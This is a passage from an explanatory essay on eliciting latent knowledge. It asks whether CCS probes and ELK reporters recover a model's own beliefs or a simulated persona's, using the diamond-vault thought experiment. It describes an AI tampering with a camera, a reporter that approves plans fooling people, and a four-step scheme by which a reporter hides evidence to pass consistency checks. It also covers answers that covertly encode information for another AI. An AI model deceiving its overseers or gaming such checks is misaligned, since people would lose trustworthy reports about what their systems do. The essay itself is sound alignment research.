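Farquhar and colleagues expect that future methods with more rules will ignore trivial distractions, such as random words added to a text, but they don't expect those methods to ignore the beliefs of other agents. To do that, a method would need a property that the model's own knowledge has and a simulated agent's knowledge lacks. In their post, they write that they spent some time looking for one and didn't find it, though someone else might. They are more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to help directly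 with alignment strategies, and 70% confident that the same is true of unsupervised consistency methods in general.

### Real people contradict themselves

The general argument covers only personas with coherent beliefs, and real people's beliefs often aren't coherent. Someone might be 90% sure that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. After hearing an astronaut say that nothing people have built can be seen from there, they might give that claim a 30% chance of being true without noticing the conflict. The two claims can't both be true, so probabilities that add up to 120% would fail the test. If a model represented people's beliefs accurately, contradictions included, and its own beliefs were more coherent, a large enough set of consistency rules could rule out the people's beliefs and leave the model's.

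This objection is serious, but Farquhar and colleagues state without proof that features representing agents' beliefs will naturally satisfy the consistency properties of knowledge. Networks can also represent authors with incoherent beliefs, such as the type in Andreas's encyclopedia who believed contradictory propositions.

But there is good reason to expect a model to represent coherent personas as well. Much of its training text comes from writers who tried not to contradict themselves, at least within a single piece. Many personas also aren't particular people. A persona might be a textbook's narrator, or simply "someone who thinks the Great Wall is visible from the Moon". In the second case, the model would have to infer the persona's other beliefs from that one, and inferred beliefs will probably fit together better than those a real person picked up over many years.

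Simulated agents don't have to be human either. Farquhar and colleagues suggest in their post that a very capable model might represent an agent almost identical to itself that is wrong about the one point a researcher is asking about. A model might use such an agent because imagining being wrong is a useful way to reason. This is speculative, but the agent's beliefs could be coherent. If we assume that N is false, we remove the 0.97 from the model's own credences in the table and rescale the other two so that they add up to 1. The credence for W becomes 0.02 / 0.03, or 0.67, and the credence for another structure becomes 0.33. The resulting credences obey every rule of probability and match the model's on everything that doesn't depend on N.

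Recent evidence also suggests that personas interfere with attempts to detect truth from a model's activations. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing personas whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested whether eight probes from earlier work flagged the falsehoods or followed the persona's beliefs. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came under the same persona prompt. These results don't show how coherent the personas' beliefs are.

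The model's own beliefs may also be no more coherent than the persona's, though the objection assumes they are. Fifty yes-or-no statements can be true or false in more than a quadrillion combinations, and a coherent reasoner's credences must be consistent across all of them. Farquhar and colleagues note that even approximating these probabilities is at least NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They suspect that a superintelligence able to gain a decisive strategic advantage would be easier to build than one with a mostly coherent Bayesian model of the world.

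Betz and Richardson are more optimistic in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, where they argue that suitably trained language models hold coherent degrees of belief and revise them rationally in response to new evidence. They trained versions of T5, an older Google model, on artificial texts designed for the purpose. Even if they are right, their findings don't tell us much about a model trained on text by millions of people who disagree.

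Herrmann and Levinstein expect neither humans nor language models to be perfectly coherent, and they treat coherence as a matter of degree. A practical test would then have to tolerate small violations, so the beliefs a model attributes to a mildly inconsistent person would also pass.

Ranking candidates by coherence could even select the wrong one. Suppose the model's own credences were 0.02 for W and 0.99 for N, perhaps because it learned about them from different sources. They add up to 1.01, slightly over the limit of 1. The persona's credences of 0.90 and 0.05 stay within the limit, so the persona would rank higher despite being wrong about both statements. This might happen often, because a model's own beliefs cover an enormous range of subjects and may not fit together perfectly, while a persona built around one doctrine could have a small set of beliefs that all follow from it.

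To find out which set of beliefs is more coherent, researchers would have to measure both in the same model, and the probes they use could mislead them. Levinstein and Herrmann fitted probes to labelled statements that mostly contained no negation. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions. A probe like this would make even perfectly coherent beliefs look contradictory.

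### The same answers under different interpretations

A more abstract version of the problem appears in formal logic, where a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation. An interpretation assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each property. Under the usual interpretation, the set of things visible from the Moon includes the Pacific but not the Great Wall, so "the Pacific is visible from the Moon" is true and "the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" is false.

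We can now swap the two objects everywhere, so that "the Pacific" names the Wall, "the Great Wall" names the ocean, and the set for "visible from the Moon" includes the Wall but not the ocean. "The Pacific is visible from the Moon" is still true, and "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" is still false. This works for any rearrangement of objects, because an object belongs to a set exactly when its replacement belongs to the rearranged set. A longer list of answers therefore wouldn't reveal the swap.

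Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal system, has an interpretation that makes them all true. The persona's answers about the Moon are consistent, so they have such an interpretation. For example, "visible from the Moon" could mean "visible from the Moon according to the persona". The consistency of the answers therefore doesn't show that they describe the actual Moon.

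Reading beliefs from activations also requires someone to interpret which pattern in the network stands for which claim. If the only requirement is that the answers are consistent, many assignments of patterns to claims will work, and a larger network has more patterns to choose from. As with Alice, checking against known answers can't distinguish between assignments that agree on every answer checked.

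This alone proves less about real probes than it might seem to. Most of the alternative interpretations are bizarre and would take a very complicated probe to read, so researchers can rule them out by allowing only simple probes. "True according to the persona" is harder to rule out, because computing what the persona thinks helps a network predict text. Zhu and colleagues' probes show that a character's beliefs can be easy to read.

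## How does this relate to the human simulator and the direct translator?

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is about how to train an AI system to report facts that it uses to make predictions but that people can't observe. Researchers usually call this problem ELK. The paper, which appeared a year before CCS, describes how a method could return what a person would think instead of what is true. Most of the discussion concerns an imaginary vault.

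### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

The vault holds a diamond and is full of devices for stopping thieves. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but the devices are too complicated for them to operate, so an AI system does it. Its main part is the predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. The owners rate some predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video this model rates highly.

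The search may find a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or one that makes the camera show a diamond after a thief has taken it. The predicted video looks fine, so the plan gets a high rating. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must model the interference with the camera, so its activations should carry that information. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on the AI being unable to fool the cameras.

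The owners consider adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" To train it, they need questions they can answer with confidence, so they let a weak AI run the vault. Anyone who studies the video and this AI's actions can tell what happened. It sometimes tampers with the camera too, but so clumsily that people notice. The owners hope that a reporter trained on these easy cases will also answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow.

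### Where the two reporters disagree

Christiano, Cotra and Xu work through what training might produce if the predictor and the owners both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with probabilities for how each one depends on others, so someone who observes a few can infer the rest. The predictor's variables may not match a human's. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

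A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the world into the human's. It searches the predictor's points in space until it finds the diamond, then checks which value in the human's model matches that location. A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, works out what a human would infer from them, and gives that as its answer.

To compare them, take a robber who steals the diamond behind a screen that shows a film of it still in place. In early 2022, the research group behind the ELK problem offered prizes for solutions, and the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* include a series of such robberies. The screen takes one second to go up in the first, half a second in the second, and so on. In the tenth, it goes up entirely between two frames of the video. The reporters would answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"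 as follows:

| Case | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber openly carries the diamond out | Yes | No | No |
| Robberies 1 to 9, where the screen is visible going up | Yes | No | No |
| Robbery 10, where it isn't | No | No | Yes |

Only the first three rows can supply reliable training data. The two reporters give the same answers there, so they have the same loss and the labels don't favour either one. Someone labelling the tenth robbery from the video would answer "yes", and that mistake would favour the human simulator. The owners would then have a system that searches for plans that look good to people and a reporter that approves any plan that fools people.

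Better labels would rule out some human simulators but not all of them. Someone could operate the vault by hand, try to fool other people, and then label the data accurately because they know what they did. A reporter that simulated an ordinary viewer would miss some of their tricks. A reporter that simulated a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of would catch them. But it would still miss a plan based on a physical effect in transistors that people don't know about. Christiano and colleagues make a similar argument for labels produced by people with AI assistants. The simulated human can therefore be much better informed than any actual person, which makes the simulator harder to detect on questions that people can check.

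*ELK Proposal*, a forum post about training the AI to think via a simulated human, tries to make honesty useful to the predictor. The predictor must hand its work to the simulated human partway through, and it should get more useful work back if it describes the situation accurately. This defeats the basic human simulator, which wastes the simulated human's thinking time. But Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, found that a predictor could also use that time by showing the simulated human what imaginary extra cameras would record. This works in every training case but fails when a plan would fool the imaginary cameras as well. *ELK Proposal* estimates a 90% chance that every simple design has such a counterexample.

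### Comparing answers across cases

Both reporters can give sensible answers about any single case, so Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing a reporter's answers across many cases. A human simulator that reports a theft in the ninth robbery of a series but not in the tenth looks suspicious, because the two robberies are almost identical. One prize entry proposed penalizing reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's activations change only a little. But a predictor might store facts as something like sentences, where adding "not" reverses the meaning but barely changes the activations. An honest reporter's answers would then change abruptly too.

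Another check looks for strange correlations. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. Across all cases, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. Some plans have a harmless-looking property X, such as repeatedly reading the same place in a computer's memory, which can corrupt nearby memory and help disable the camera. The predictor has learned this, so it gives tampering a 49% chance when X is present. People can notice X but don't know that it matters, so they still give tampering a 1% chance.

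In cases with X, the predictor therefore assigns about a 50% probability to the diamond looking safe, while a human would assign 2%. The human simulator takes the predictor's distribution over videos and explains each video as a human would. When the diamond looks safe, a human considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the human simulator assigns about 25% to each. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the video.

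| In cases with X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond really safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | about 0.5% | under 1% |
| Both, if the two were independent | about 0.5% | about 6% |

The human simulator's answers about tampering and safety are negatively correlated, and penalising this correlation would favour the direct translator. Tampering and safety might not be independent in reality, for instance if the vault can only do one at a time. But the human simulator would still show a stronger negative correlation than the direct translator whenever the diamond looks safe more often than people expect.

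This check goes beyond the rules of probability, which can't reject the human simulator's percentages. By the argument about coherent personas, those percentages are coherent and could be correct in some possible world. They look wrong because they combine two models that don't fit together. Someone who expected the diamond to look safe in 2% of these cases would be very surprised to see it look safe in half of them, and would suspect that X mattered. The human simulator never makes this inference because it treats each case separately. To use the check, people have to judge that the pattern is more likely to come from a mismatch between two models than from something they don't understand about the world.

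### A reporter that learns to look consistent

Training with this penalty might instead produce a reporter that simulates a human and then hides the evidence. Christiano and colleagues sketch how it could work:

1. Work out what a human would conclude from the video.
2. Find a property X of the present case for which such conclusions would produce a suspicious correlation between two other facts, such as tampering and the diamond's safety.
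3. Adjust the answers to push the correlation in the opposite direction, while keeping them compatible with the video.
4. Repeat this for other properties until the penalty is low enough.

This reporter would still hide thefts that people can't detect. It could get a lower penalty than the direct translator, because it can add correlations in whichever direction the check rewards. Ideally, honest answers would always get the lowest penalty, but they will sometimes conflict with people's expectations, which contain systematic errors. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether this rules out the whole approach.

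Cheating in this way also takes computation. To push a correlation in the right direction, the reporter has to determine whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance that the diamond will look safe, given X. It could do this by running the predictor on many cases with X, but with an enormous predictor, that might take more computation than translating honestly. The counterexample therefore assumes that the reporter can use a model of intermediate size. If the human's Bayes net has size N, the intermediate model might have size 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N. The reporter could then run the intermediate model many times with relatively little computation and correct the errors these runs reveal.

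This seems to be the weakest step. A model only twice the size of the human's would miss much of what the predictor has learned, so the reporter would fail some checks that a direct translator passes. Training could still favour this reporter over the direct translator if it corrected the largest errors and computation were penalised heavily enough. That depends on the predictor and on the size of each penalty.

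Christiano and colleagues suspect that some cheating strategy can always pass consistency checks, because otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth. Checks could still help by making cheating take more computation than honesty. This requires that the reporter can't predict which other cases its answers will be compared with. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about a verifier with limited computing power who questions two powerful provers. If the provers can't communicate, the verifier can check a much broader class of claims than with one prover, because each prover's false answers must be consistent with the other's, whatever the other was asked. The reporter must also be unable to find people's errors with little computation, and training has to reward it for saving computation.

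They call their argument against the check "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some check gives direct translation a large advantage in computation. Even a partial success could be useful. If scoring best involved working out the honest answer and then sometimes reporting something else, researchers might be able to extract the part that works out the honest answer.

The approach that most excited Christiano and colleagues in 2021 was to examine why a reporter is consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven. A direct translator's answers might meet this expectation because the predictor has a unit for each of these facts and a strong connection between them. A human simulator's answers meet it because the simulator searches for stories that people would find consistent. Checking the reason would use more information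 than checking the answers, so the argument about coherent personas wouldn't apply to it directly. But Christiano and colleagues admit they don't have a good definition of a "reason", which they would need to turn the idea into a training method.

### Rewarding answers that vary

The prize competition drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. One group of entries proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to changes in the predictor's activations. This was meant to favor the direct translator, whose answers differ if the diamond is safe in one case and stolen behind a perfect fake image in another. The human simulator gives the same answers in both cases because the videos are the same.

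The counterexample is a human simulator that answers at random, using the predictor's activations as a random seed, the number from which a computer starts generating random choices. Suppose a person watching the video would be 95% sure that the diamond is there. The reporter picks a possible world with the probabilities that person would assign, so it answers yes in about 95 of 100 such cases and no in the other five. Its answers change with the activations, but which five cases get a no has nothing to do with whether the diamond was stolen.

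The reporter picks an entire world each time, so its answers about one case also fit together. If it reports that the diamond is missing, its answers about the thief and the camera will agree with that, so a check on a single case would find nothing wrong.

Other entries rewarded the reporter for answers that help a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. This can fail because the reporter could hide information for that AI in its choice of words, or in made-up answers to questions people are unsure about. Several entrants responded by allowing only a few answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. The consistency requirement helps because it could greatly increase the computation needed to hide information.

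They may still let a reporter encode information in its choice among consistent worlds that fit the video, for instance by varying what it reports about the dark side of the moon. People could exclude such irrelevant questions, but where they can't tell whether tampering occurred, the answer about tampering can also vary. The Alignment Research Center thought this required a substantial extra assumption about what a reporter could compute, and gave prizes to proposals that only this kind of counterexample could defeat.

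### Reporters and probes

In a language model, the network corresponds to the predictor and a probe corresponds to the reporter. A direct translator reports the model's own beliefs, while a human simulator reports the beliefs the model attributes to a human observer. Those beliefs match the typical human's if the simulated observer is an ordinary viewer, and are closer to those of Alice, the rheumatologist, if the observer is an expert. Christiano and colleagues warn that someone searching a network for a neuron that represents the diamond might instead find one for "human thinks there is a diamond". They suggest that researchers might rule out such a neuron by examining its relationships with other neurons, though they expect this to get much harder when human concepts correspond to complicated patterns in the network.

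A reporter may itself be a large network, and it could learn to simulate a human even if the predictor contained no model of one. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on this possibility because stopping a reporter from using the predictor's model of humans wouldn't stop it from building its own. A linear probe can't simulate anyone, so it can detect a persona's belief only if the network has already computed it.

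This limits what can go wrong with a probe, but it also removes the main defence against the consistent-looking reporter, which is to penalise computation. Such a penalty can count against a reporter that has to run its own simulation. A linear probe uses the same amount of computation whichever feature it reads, and the network has already simulated the persona.

It then matters whether a model that plays two characters represents each character's knowledge in every text or only in texts where that character appears. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) raises both possibilities, and suggests there might also be a central persona that the context adjusts. If the knowledge is always present, a probe could read a truthful character's knowledge while an untruthful one determines the output. This would help with eliciting knowledge, but a search without labels might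 just as easily find the untruthful character's beliefs in a text that never mentions that character.

The simulated agent doesn't have to be human. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the ELK problem with causal influence diagrams, which show how variables affect one another, what an agent can observe and what it gets rewarded for. The paper's example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so the AI's reward can't depend on whether its answers about sunshine are true.

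Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that relies on feedback and looks only at behaviour can't guarantee an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct. The method may instead produce an agent that simulates whatever evaluates its answers. Suppose the developers check its answers about wind against a second weather station. An agent that reports the wind and one that predicts the station's reading get the same reward until the station's instrument jams. The agent that predicts the reading would be simulating an instrument, so its answers wouldn't depend on any human's opinion.

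The theorem doesn't show that training will usually produce such an agent, and it doesn't cover methods that read activations. The theorems of Farquhar and colleagues cover one such method, CCS.

Some current work deliberately aims to elicit an imagined evaluator's beliefs. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator to motivate training a model under evaluators of varying quality, each labelled by quality. The aim is for the model to generalise to an ideal evaluator in deployment. Entrants in the prize competition had similar ideas, and the Alignment Research Center objected that a model could learn how each kind of evaluator in the training data behaves and then generalise badly to one that never appears there. The model's answers would be the beliefs it attributes to an ideal evaluator, and they would match its own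 only if it imagined that evaluator as knowing everything the model had learned.

### Worst-case and average-case standards

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible situation, even an unlikely one, where it would fail. They accept that a real predictor would be messier than a Bayes net, but they still reject any method that fails when the predictor is a Bayes net. They do this because a method that works on today's systems might stop working soon after AI overtakes people in important areas, leaving too little time to develop another. In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution to this worst-case version of the problem exists.

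Most experiments apply an average-case standard. Researchers run a method on selected models and datasets and report how often it gives the right answer. The original CCS results, for example, show that the method often found something related to the truth in the models tested, but none of the questions was like the tenth robbery.

A failure means something different under each standard. When the breaker wins, we learn that a method isn't guaranteed to work, because it would fail with some possible predictor, but we don't learn how likely a real network is to resemble that predictor. The theorems about CCS likewise don't show what training will find. A failed experiment shows that the problem occurs in at least one real network, which no thought experiment can do. But the cause might be a particular prompt or layer that researchers could change, and a method that fails on one model may work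 on another.

Christiano and colleagues also describe what they would do if they had to use a powerful AI without a worst-case solution. They would train many different reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. Picking reporters that agree with one another wouldn't help, because human simulators would also agree. Heeding a single warning makes more sense, because a reporter that fails in the way they describe will usually give the same reassuring answer as a fooled human. This argument fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms. It also requires knowing which answer is the worrying one, and for many questions, such as whether an untested molecule slows arthritis, neither yes nor no is a warning.

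## Could all the candidates be listed and the model's own beliefs picked out?

If only a few sets of beliefs passed the consistency tests, researchers could list them all and use other evidence to pick out the model's own. Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, proposed this in a December 2022 post accompanying the paper. He already expected attributed beliefs to be a problem. He guessed that the language models of the time might represent only "what a human would say", and he thought CCS might well find this in a much more capable model too.

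His proposal rests on four hypotheses about a future model that knows things no human knows:

1. The model consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features, meaning features that satisfy the consistency objective whether or not they track truth.
2. Researchers can find all of them with something like CCS.
3. One of them is what the model itself takes to be true.
4. Researchers can pick that one out without labels.

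Burns usually imagined that the last step would take 1 to 3 bits of information, enough to pick out one of two to eight candidates. He thought that even 10 bits, enough for 1,024 candidates, probably wouldn't be very different. He called the proposal a rough sketch and assumed that the model wouldn't try to disguise its representations.

### How many points of view does a network represent?

Burns argues that the list would be short because networks represent what helps them predict text. For most questions, it helps to work out whether an answer is true and whether a human would believe it, but it rarely helps to work out whether Bill Gates would believe it, unless the text mentions him.

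Farquhar and colleagues disagree that the list would be short. They expect features for the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people to be useful for predicting text on the internet. A network has room for many such features, because it can store more features than it has activations by letting their directions overlap slightly. In their post about the paper, they admit that they have no solid empirical evidence against a short list. Huben, whose objection they cite, thought that a model skilled at playing roles might have hundreds of truth-like features.

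Another part of Burns's post gives some support to the longer list. He suggests that a model might simulate each speaker who is likely enough to have written a text. The first sentence of a forum comment about vaccines could come from a doctor, a worried parent or a conspiracy theorist. A model that simulates all three would represent three points of view, even though the text names nobody. The candidates would also change from text to text, so a list made with one prompt could be incomplete. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that some features appear only with particular prompts, and that the model's own knowledge may be one of them.

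A few hundred candidates would still be within Burns's margin, since picking one out of 300 takes only about 8.2 bits of information. Picking one out of a million would take about 20 bits. The length of the list is therefore a serious problem only if that information is hard to get.

### Counting directions

CCS searches for directions in the activations, and there can be far more directions than points of view. A commenter on Burns's post describes an extreme case in which a network has d activations and uses each one for a single fact. Each activation is 1 when a text affirms its fact, −1 when the text denies it, and 0 when the text is about something else.

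With d = 3, the "Yes" texts for the three facts have activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the "No" texts have the negatives of these. If a probe's three coefficients are each 1 or −1, its sums for the "Yes" and "No" texts of any fact differ only in sign. σ turns such a pair into scores that add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. If we multiply the coefficients by 5, the scores become about 0.993 and 0.007, and the confidence term is about 0.00005.

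There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such probes. They all have the same loss, and together they give every possible set of answers. Normalisation, which the commenter leaves out, removes only two of the eight. The average "Yes" text is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and subtracting it gives the sums in the last column.

| Coefficients | Answers to the three questions | Sums for the "Yes" texts after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
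| (1, 1, 1) | yes, yes, yes | 0, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1, −1) | yes, yes, no | ⅔, ⅔, −1⅓ |
| (1, −1, 1) | yes, no, yes | ⅔, −1⅓, ⅔ |
| (−1, 1, 1) | no, yes, yes | −1⅓, ⅔, ⅔ |
| (1, −1, −1) | yes, no, no | 1⅓, −⅔, −⅔ |
| (−1, 1, −1) | no, yes, no | −⅔, 1⅓, −⅔ |
| (−1, −1, 1) | no, no, yes | −⅔, −⅔, 1⅓ |
| (−1, −1, −1) | no, no, no | 0, 0, 0 |

With d activations there are 2ᵈ such directions. GPT-J, one of the models in the original CCS experiments, has 4,096 activations in each layer for each token, which gives 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ directions, a number with more than 1,200 digits.

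The commenter doesn't expect a real network to store every fact separately. But it might store facts in groups, such as the claims that Democrats accept and Republicans reject, and the same arithmetic applies to groups. If truth later became useful, the network could get it by combining the existing groups in the right way. The truth would then be one of many combinations with equally low loss.

Another commenter replied that a network can't have exponentially many features, because it has to compute them with a limited number of weights. The commenter estimated that the number of features grows no faster than about d² log d. For a network as wide as GPT-J, ignoring constant factors, that is over a hundred million. Picking one of those would take about 27 bits, compared with 4,096 bits for the directions.

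One commenter is counting the features a network computes, and the other is counting the combinations of those features. In the example with three facts, the network computes three features, and the eight directions are combinations of them. A large network could never use most of its combinations, but CCS accepts any direction with a low loss, whether or not the network uses it. To benefit from the smaller number, researchers would need a search that accepts only features the network computes, and the first commenter didn't know what conditions would achieve this.

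### Making the list

Burns suggested finding all the candidates by finding one truth-like feature, then looking for another that has a low loss and is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind on UnifiedQA and GPT-J. Roger ran CCS 20 times and required each new probe's direction to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, for example, it was 92% for the first probe and 91% for the second.

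Combinations of these probes often worked well too. Choosing one of the 20 probes takes about 4.3 bits, but choosing a combination takes 20 bits if each probe can be included or left out. Roger concluded that a few bits wouldn't be enough to identify the model's beliefs.

Burns replied that different directions may amount to the same feature. Suppose all true texts have activations near (1, 1) and all false ones near (−1, −1). A probe that reads only the first activation and a probe that reads only the second have orthogonal directions, but they sort the texts identically.

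Burns thought another of Roger's results seemed to support this reading. Roger removed a single direction from the activations, the one running from the average false text to the average true text. Both CCS and probes fitted to correct answers then fell to about 50% accuracy, which suggested to Burns that there was only one truth-like feature. But a commenter on Roger's post got a similar result with artificial data in which two separate dimensions each carried information about the answer. Roger's result may therefore reflect how linear classifiers work more than how the network stores truth.

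The 20 probes could be 20 copies of one point of view or a mixture of several, and researchers can't tell which from accuracy alone. Two probes that are each 91% accurate might make exactly the same mistakes, or they might disagree on as many as 18% of the questions. Researchers would have to compare the probes' answers on questions where personas differ. Roger used only datasets on which a probe fitted to correct answers was at least 90% accurate, such as film reviews, and most personas would agree about those.

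Burns's requirement that each new feature be uncorrelated with the earlier ones would avoid listing copies, but it could also exclude the model's own beliefs. Suppose the model's own answers and those of Alice, the fictional rheumatologist, differ on 2 questions in 100, and both answer yes half the time. The correlation between their answers is then 0.96. If the search found Alice's beliefs first, it would skip the model's own because the two are so highly correlated.

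### Would the model's own beliefs be on the list?

Picking a candidate by elimination only works if the right one is on the list. Burns uses a thought experiment to argue that it is. A prompt contains questions that no human can answer, each followed by the correct answer. A model that is good at prediction and has the relevant information should also answer the next question correctly. It can do this only by working out which answers are right, so its activations should represent whether an answer is true.

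Nobody can write that prompt, because nobody has the answers. Burns suggests wording a prompt so that the model considers it possible that a truthful speaker with superhuman knowledge wrote the text, and would therefore benefit from simulating that speaker. In the comments, he gave a probability of about 75 to 80% that a future model will represent the truth of such statements or that people can easily get it to, with most of that probability on the second possibility.

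But a truthful speaker with superhuman knowledge is another persona, and its answers, like those of the ideal evaluator in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, may not match the model's own beliefs. The speaker's answers may be good enough for someone who only wants the truth, but getting them doesn't show that the method has found what the model itself believes.

A commenter raised the related concern that training on human text might lead a model to represent the worldview of the most accurate authors rather than the truth. A probe for that worldview could give sensible answers to new questions but would repeat any mistake those authors share. Burns thought this was probably right by default in many settings, though he expected truth to still help with prediction in some of them.

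Farquhar and colleagues describe this in their post as one of their central disagreements with Burns and his coauthors. They see no evidence that the features CCS has found include the model's own knowledge, as opposed to a simulated entity's.

### How much a label can tell

Suppose the list is complete and does include the model's own beliefs. The obvious next step is to check the candidates against a few questions with known answers. A yes-or-no label provides at most one bit, and it provides that much only if the question divides the remaining candidates evenly. If the candidates are equally likely and a share s of them answers yes, the label provides on average

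−s · log₂ s − (1 − s) · log₂(1 − s) bits.

For eight candidates, this gives:

| How the eight candidates answer | Average information from the label |
|---|---|
| 4 yes, 4 no | 1 bit |
| 6 yes, 2 no | 0.81 bits |
| 7 yes, 1 no | 0.54 bits |
| 8 yes, 0 no | 0 bits |

If each label halves the list of candidates, three labels are enough to identify one of eight, and ten are enough for 1,024. In the example with three facts, one label for each fact would identify a single direction. Labelling only the first two facts would leave two directions, which disagree only about the third. Labelling the first two facts again in different words wouldn't help choose between them.

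To choose between the model's own beliefs and Alice's, researchers need a labelled question on which the two sets of beliefs differ. If they differ on 2% of the questions that people can answer, a random set of 50 labelled questions has about a 36% chance of including no such question, and a set of 200 has less than a 2% chance. But if they differ only on questions like the one about the untested molecule, researchers can't tell them apart with any number of labels.

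It would be even harder to rule out the near-copy of the model that Farquhar and colleagues imagine, which is wrong only about the point in question. Labels for other questions would not help, because the model and the near-copy would answer them identically. Researchers would need to know the answer to the same question they want the model to answer for them.

Labels also record what is true, which isn't always what the model believes. Suppose a model's own beliefs are right on 90% of the questions used, with the errors scattered at random. Then even a label that divides the candidates evenly provides only about 0.53 bits instead of 1, so researchers need roughly twice as many labels. The errors may not be random, and wherever the model is wrong and Alice is right, a label counts against the model's own beliefs.

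Burns's estimate of 1 to 3 bits describes the length of the list and doesn't show that anyone can obtain those bits. He proposed two tests that he hoped would provide them without labels.

### Looking for "I don't know"

Burns's first test is for a list with two candidates, one for what a human would say and one for what the model believes. It uses questions that the model can answer and people can't. The human candidate should give these a probability near 50%, while the candidate for the model's own beliefs should give a confident yes or no. The question about the molecule would work well, because the typical human has no opinion on it.

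A commenter objected that people can be confident and wrong, especially when they believe they have all the relevant facts. In the tenth vault robbery, for example, anyone watching the video would be sure that the diamond was safe. Burns answered that researchers can choose questions on which people clearly have no opinion. The commenter agreed that this might work.

A test that rejects unsure candidates might rule out a typical human's beliefs, but a persona can be confident. Alice is human, and her suspicion of new drugs makes her confident that the molecule doesn't work. A simulated superhuman expert would answer all the hard questions confidently, and so would the near-copy. If the model's own credence that the molecule works is 0.9 and the near-copy's is 0.1, they are equally confident and both pass.

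CCS also measures uncertainty poorly. Roger found that its probes were often overconfident on questions they hadn't been trained on, and sometimes rated both the "Yes" and "No" texts as true. Their loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.20, which is worse than scoring every text 0.4. If a probe scores both texts 0.95, the average p̃ is 0.5, the same as when both scores are 0.5. Only the second case looks like "I don't know", so researchers would have to examine the two scores separately.

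Burns didn't think new questions were a serious problem. CCS needs no labels, so researchers can include the hard questions in its training data. But the CCS loss would then reward confident scores on those questions, which could hide the uncertainty the test is meant to detect.

### Looking for lies

The second test is for a list that contains the model's own beliefs and the statements of a simulated AI system that deceives people. Researchers have both sets of answers but don't know which is which. They do know which questions the deceiver lies about, because those are the questions where the two sets disagree.

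Burns suggests that lying has to be deliberate, so the network's representation of the deceiver should include information about when it is lying. Researchers would mark the questions on which the two candidates disagree, then try to predict which questions are marked, using the representations behind each candidate separately. The candidate whose representations predict the marks better would be the deceiver.

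This requires researchers to separate the representations behind the two candidates. CCS doesn't separate them, because each of its candidates is a direction in the same list of activations. If both predictions started from the full list, they would use the same information and do equally well. Running the network once in each role would separate the representations, but researchers would need a prompt that brings out the model's own beliefs, and they have no way to check that a prompt does this.

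The test also depends on the deceiver having more information about its lies than an honest candidate has. It may not, because someone who investigates fraud may be very good at predicting when other people will lie, and a model's own information about the world presumably includes which subjects people lie about. Burns also assumes that the simulated deceiver doesn't know about the test. He thinks this is likely, because the network would be simulating the deceiver for reasons unrelated to the test.

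Even if the test works on deceivers, it won't identify personas that are sincerely mistaken. Alice says no about the molecule because she believes the answer is no, so there is no lie to keep track of. The near-copy isn't lying either. Its answers differ from the model's own on one point, but Burns's argument gives no way to predict which candidate's representations would carry more information about that difference. A researcher who ran the test might get a clear result and reject the wrong candidate.

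### Using the whole list

Another suggestion in the comments on Burns's post avoids choosing a candidate. Researchers would start with some plans that are obviously good. For each new plan, they would search for a highly consistent candidate that rates it differently from the good plans, and treat the new plan as bad if they found one. If the model's own beliefs imply that the plan is bad, those beliefs are one such candidate, so researchers should be able to catch the bad plan without knowing which candidate is the model's own.

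This rule would cause false alarms, because any coherent persona that objects to a plan can trigger one. In the example with three facts, four of the eight directions give a yes to each question and four give a no, so the rule would flag everything. The commenter would therefore exclude candidates that are too complicated or not salient enough. This would work only if the model's own beliefs were simple and salient enough to stay on the list.

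## What do these methods find when a character's opinion is in the text?

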